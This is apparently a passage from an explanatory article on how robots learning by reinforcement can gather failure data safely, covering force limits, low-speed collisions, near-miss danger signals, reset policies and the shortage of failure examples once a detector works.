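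For tasks with contact, engineers can limit the force the robot applies. The arm with the peg behaved like a spring whose stiffness the policy could set between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. If a wall blocks a 3 cm movement, the arm presses against it with 9 to 30 newtons, plus any force from impact and damping. Zhang and colleagues counted any force above 30 newtons as a failure, so the controller kept the force in many failures from going far above that threshold. If the peg and the walls can withstand 100 newtons, the robot can repeatedly exceed the 30-newton limit without breaking anything.

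Lower speed also makes collisions gentler. A cart at 0.5 m/s has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*. Their algorithm uses several networks that learn from camera images to estimate the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. The robot moves slowly while the estimate is uncertain and can speed up as it becomes more certain, so its early collisions happen at low speed.

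### From gentle failures to violent ones

A slow collision shows where an obstacle is and what it looks like just before contact. This information still applies at high speed, but the robot has to react earlier because its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed.

Suppose the cart has learned only from collisions at up to 0.5 m/s, where it needs at most 6 cm to stop. Even if its network predicts all of these collisions perfectly, it could extend the stopping distance to higher speeds in a straight line. It would then estimate 25 cm at 2 m/s, when the cart actually needs 1 m. A check that relied on this estimate would brake too late, and the cart would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

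Kahn and colleagues reduce the problem by raising the speed only as the uncertainty falls. This works only if the networks' predictions differ at speeds missing from their training data, and the experiments with world models showed that an ensemble's predictions can match and still be wrong. Engineers who know the physics can instead use data collected at low speed to calculate the stopping distance at high speed, or test at full speed with a line on the floor in place of an obstacle.

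The difference between training speed and operating speed matters in practice because, as Kiemel points out, people expect industrial robots to work fast. A detector trained on slow movements is then used at speeds its training data doesn't cover, where a mistake does more damage.

If a robot arm touches a glass at 5 newtons without breaking it, a thousand more touches at that force won't show how much force would break it. Somebody has to break a glass or look up its strength to find out. A detector that treats every unplanned contact as a failure works without this information, but it raises false alarms in tasks where the robot has to touch things.

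### Failures on recent real robots

The real-robot studies of 2025 and 2026 described earlier used very different amounts of failure data from the robot itself. The table sets them beside the two older studies that caused failures on real machines deliberately:

| Study | Real machine | Failures recorded on it for training | Other examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues, 2017 | Small drone | 11,500 crashes | – |
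| Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020 | Surgical robot | 649 of 6,000 steps | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Arm with a peg | None | 6,034 simulated steps, plus failures during simulated training |
| Cao and Bansal, 2026 | Arm throwing a tomato | 150 of 500 throws | – |
| *SafeDojo*, 2026 | Arms moving objects past a box | None in 250 demonstrations | 750 simulated collisions for each group of four tasks |

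The counts can't show which method is safest. A throw lasts many steps, so a 30% failure rate per throw isn't comparable to an 11% failure rate per step. Dropping a tomato also does less damage than bending a surgical instrument. The table leaves out the surgical robot's failures during the training that followed.

The robot arms in the three recent studies did not learn their tasks by trial and error on real hardware, so the results don't show how much damage a real robot would do if it explored with an untrained detector. To compare the damage, researchers would have to report failures per hour on the real machine, including those in the initial data, along with the number of human interventions and the cost of repairs.

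### Near misses

Engineers can learn from near misses if they replace the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with a graded danger signal. For example, if a robot stops 5 cm from a wall, the label "safe" doesn't record how close it came to crashing. Coasting at 2 m/s for one more 0.1-second step would have carried it 20 cm, far enough to hit the wall.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) gives each state a number from 0 (safe) to 1 (failed). The number can depend on a vehicle's distance to the nearest object, or on how far a block has tilted. States at 0.5 or above count as dangerous. Whenever an action brings the robot from a dangerous state back below 0.5, the computer stores that action, its reward and some features of the state.

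The computer sorts these recoveries into groups of similar states. When the robot is in danger again, it looks up the group that matches its current state. If the task policy proposes an action that has worked in this group before, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it takes the stored action with the highest reward.

The researchers combined this memory with several learning algorithms and tested them on six simulated tasks. One of the algorithms used a penalty for failures that adapted during training. The table compares its failures during training with and without the stored recoveries. The last column shows a different approach, called intrinsic fear, in which a separate network learns to treat the last steps before each failure as dangerous. All figures are relative to the method with the most failures in each task:

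| Task | No protection | Adaptive penalty | Adaptive penalty with stored recoveries | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among traps | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pushing a box among traps | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Avoiding moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Pushing a block without toppling it | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
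| Turning an egg in a robot hand | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Stored recoveries sharply reduced failures in three tasks but made no difference in the pen task. Perhaps there are few recoveries to store once a pen begins to slip, although the experiment didn't test this. Intrinsic fear did best in the task with fixed traps and worse in the other four. It used a different learning algorithm, so the labels may not be the only reason for these results. It also needs actual failures, but it gets several examples of danger from each one.

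Neither method protects a robot from the beginning. The memory of recoveries starts empty, and Hsu and colleagues first train the task policy for a short time without it. A fixed danger zone has the same weakness as the cart's fixed braking rule. If the zone begins 50 cm from the wall, a cart that enters it at 2 m/s is already certain to crash, so there is no recovery to store. The danger signal has to include speed as well as distance, and somebody has to know which hazards to measure. Near misses can reduce the number of crashes needed to learn about a known hazard, but they reveal little about an object that the sensors don't detect.

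### Turning back in time

A robot can also learn from failed attempts to return to its starting state. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues train a reset policy solely to make this return, alongside the task policy. The reset policy learns from its successes and failures to estimate which states it can return from. It takes over early if the task policy is about to enter a state from which a return looks unlikely.

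The examples of danger are now attempts in which the robot failed to return to its starting position. If it only got stuck behind a table, somebody has to carry it back, but nothing is broken. The method also saves work, because nobody has to reset the robot after a successful attempt. Kiemel notes that without such a method, engineers can't leave these robots unattended during training.

However, a reset policy starts untrained too, so it can't rescue the robot during its first attempts. Thananjeyan and colleagues add that returning all the way to the start can be inefficient or impractical. Their backup policy instead steers towards nearby safe states, because a robot halfway through a maze only needs to get away from the nearest wall. Being able to get back also doesn't rule out damage along the way, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work on safe return.

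Engineers can avoid failures altogether if they extend known safe behaviour in small steps, as Dyna-SAuR does with its region of certainty. Suppose the cart always approaches the wall at 2 m/s and at first stops 50 cm away. If it brakes 5 cm later on each run, it stops 5 cm from the wall on the tenth run and has found the latest safe braking point to within 5 cm without touching the wall.

But the track is wet in one run out of fifty, and the cart then needs more than the last 5 cm to stop. There is an 82% chance that all ten runs took place on a dry track. If they did, the data contain no sign of the longer stopping distance, and if the cart keeps braking at this point, it will hit the wall in about one run out of fifty. Small steps work for hazards that increase gradually, but a rare hazard can be missing from the data until the robot has no margin left.

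### When protection removes the examples

An effective detector of dangerous actions leaves few examples of them to learn from. If the task policy proposes 1,000 dangerous actions and the detector recognises 95% of them, the robot carries out only 50. The backup policy replaces the other 950, so the system never observes their outcomes. As the task policy improves, it also proposes fewer dangerous actions, which reduces the number of examples further.

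Safe examples soon outnumber the remaining failures. Suppose engineers add 100,000 protected steps with five failures to the 6,000 steps from the surgical robot. The share of failures falls from 10.8% to 0.6%. Random training batches from the combined data would contain so few failures that a network could reduce its average error by rating every action as low-risk. Luo and colleagues expect their critic to overestimate risk at first and to lower its estimates as the robot gathers safe experience. This helps when the early estimates are too high, but the same process can also lower the estimates for actions that are dangerous. Keeping the original failures in the training data, as *Recovery RL* does, makes this less likely.

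The computer must also store the action that was carried out, so that the critic doesn't learn from one that was only proposed. If the cart proposes to accelerate but the backup policy brakes and prevents a crash, a critic trained on the record "accelerated, no crash" would learn that accelerating is safe. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the action the robot carried out and use the proposed action only to train the task policy.

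Failures that happen despite a detector are especially valuable, because many of them show where the detector is wrong. But a good detector makes them rare, so they take a long time to collect. To guarantee that a check misses at most 1% of failures, the calibration method described earlier needs at least 99 examples of failures. A protected robot that fails once every 2,000 hours would have to run continuously for more than 22 years to produce that many. Even a hundred robots would need almost three months, and their task policies would have to stay the same throughout.

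For this reason, engineers can't rely on normal operation to keep a detector up to date. They need to keep testing dangerous actions separately, for example in front of a line on the floor or with staged failures at low force. Simulated data such as Kiemel's have an advantage because the computer chooses the starting states at random, so they don't become rarer as the robot becomes more careful. If a real failure reveals a hazard that the simulator left out, engineers can add it and generate thousands of similar cases, but someone first has to notice the failure and find its cause.
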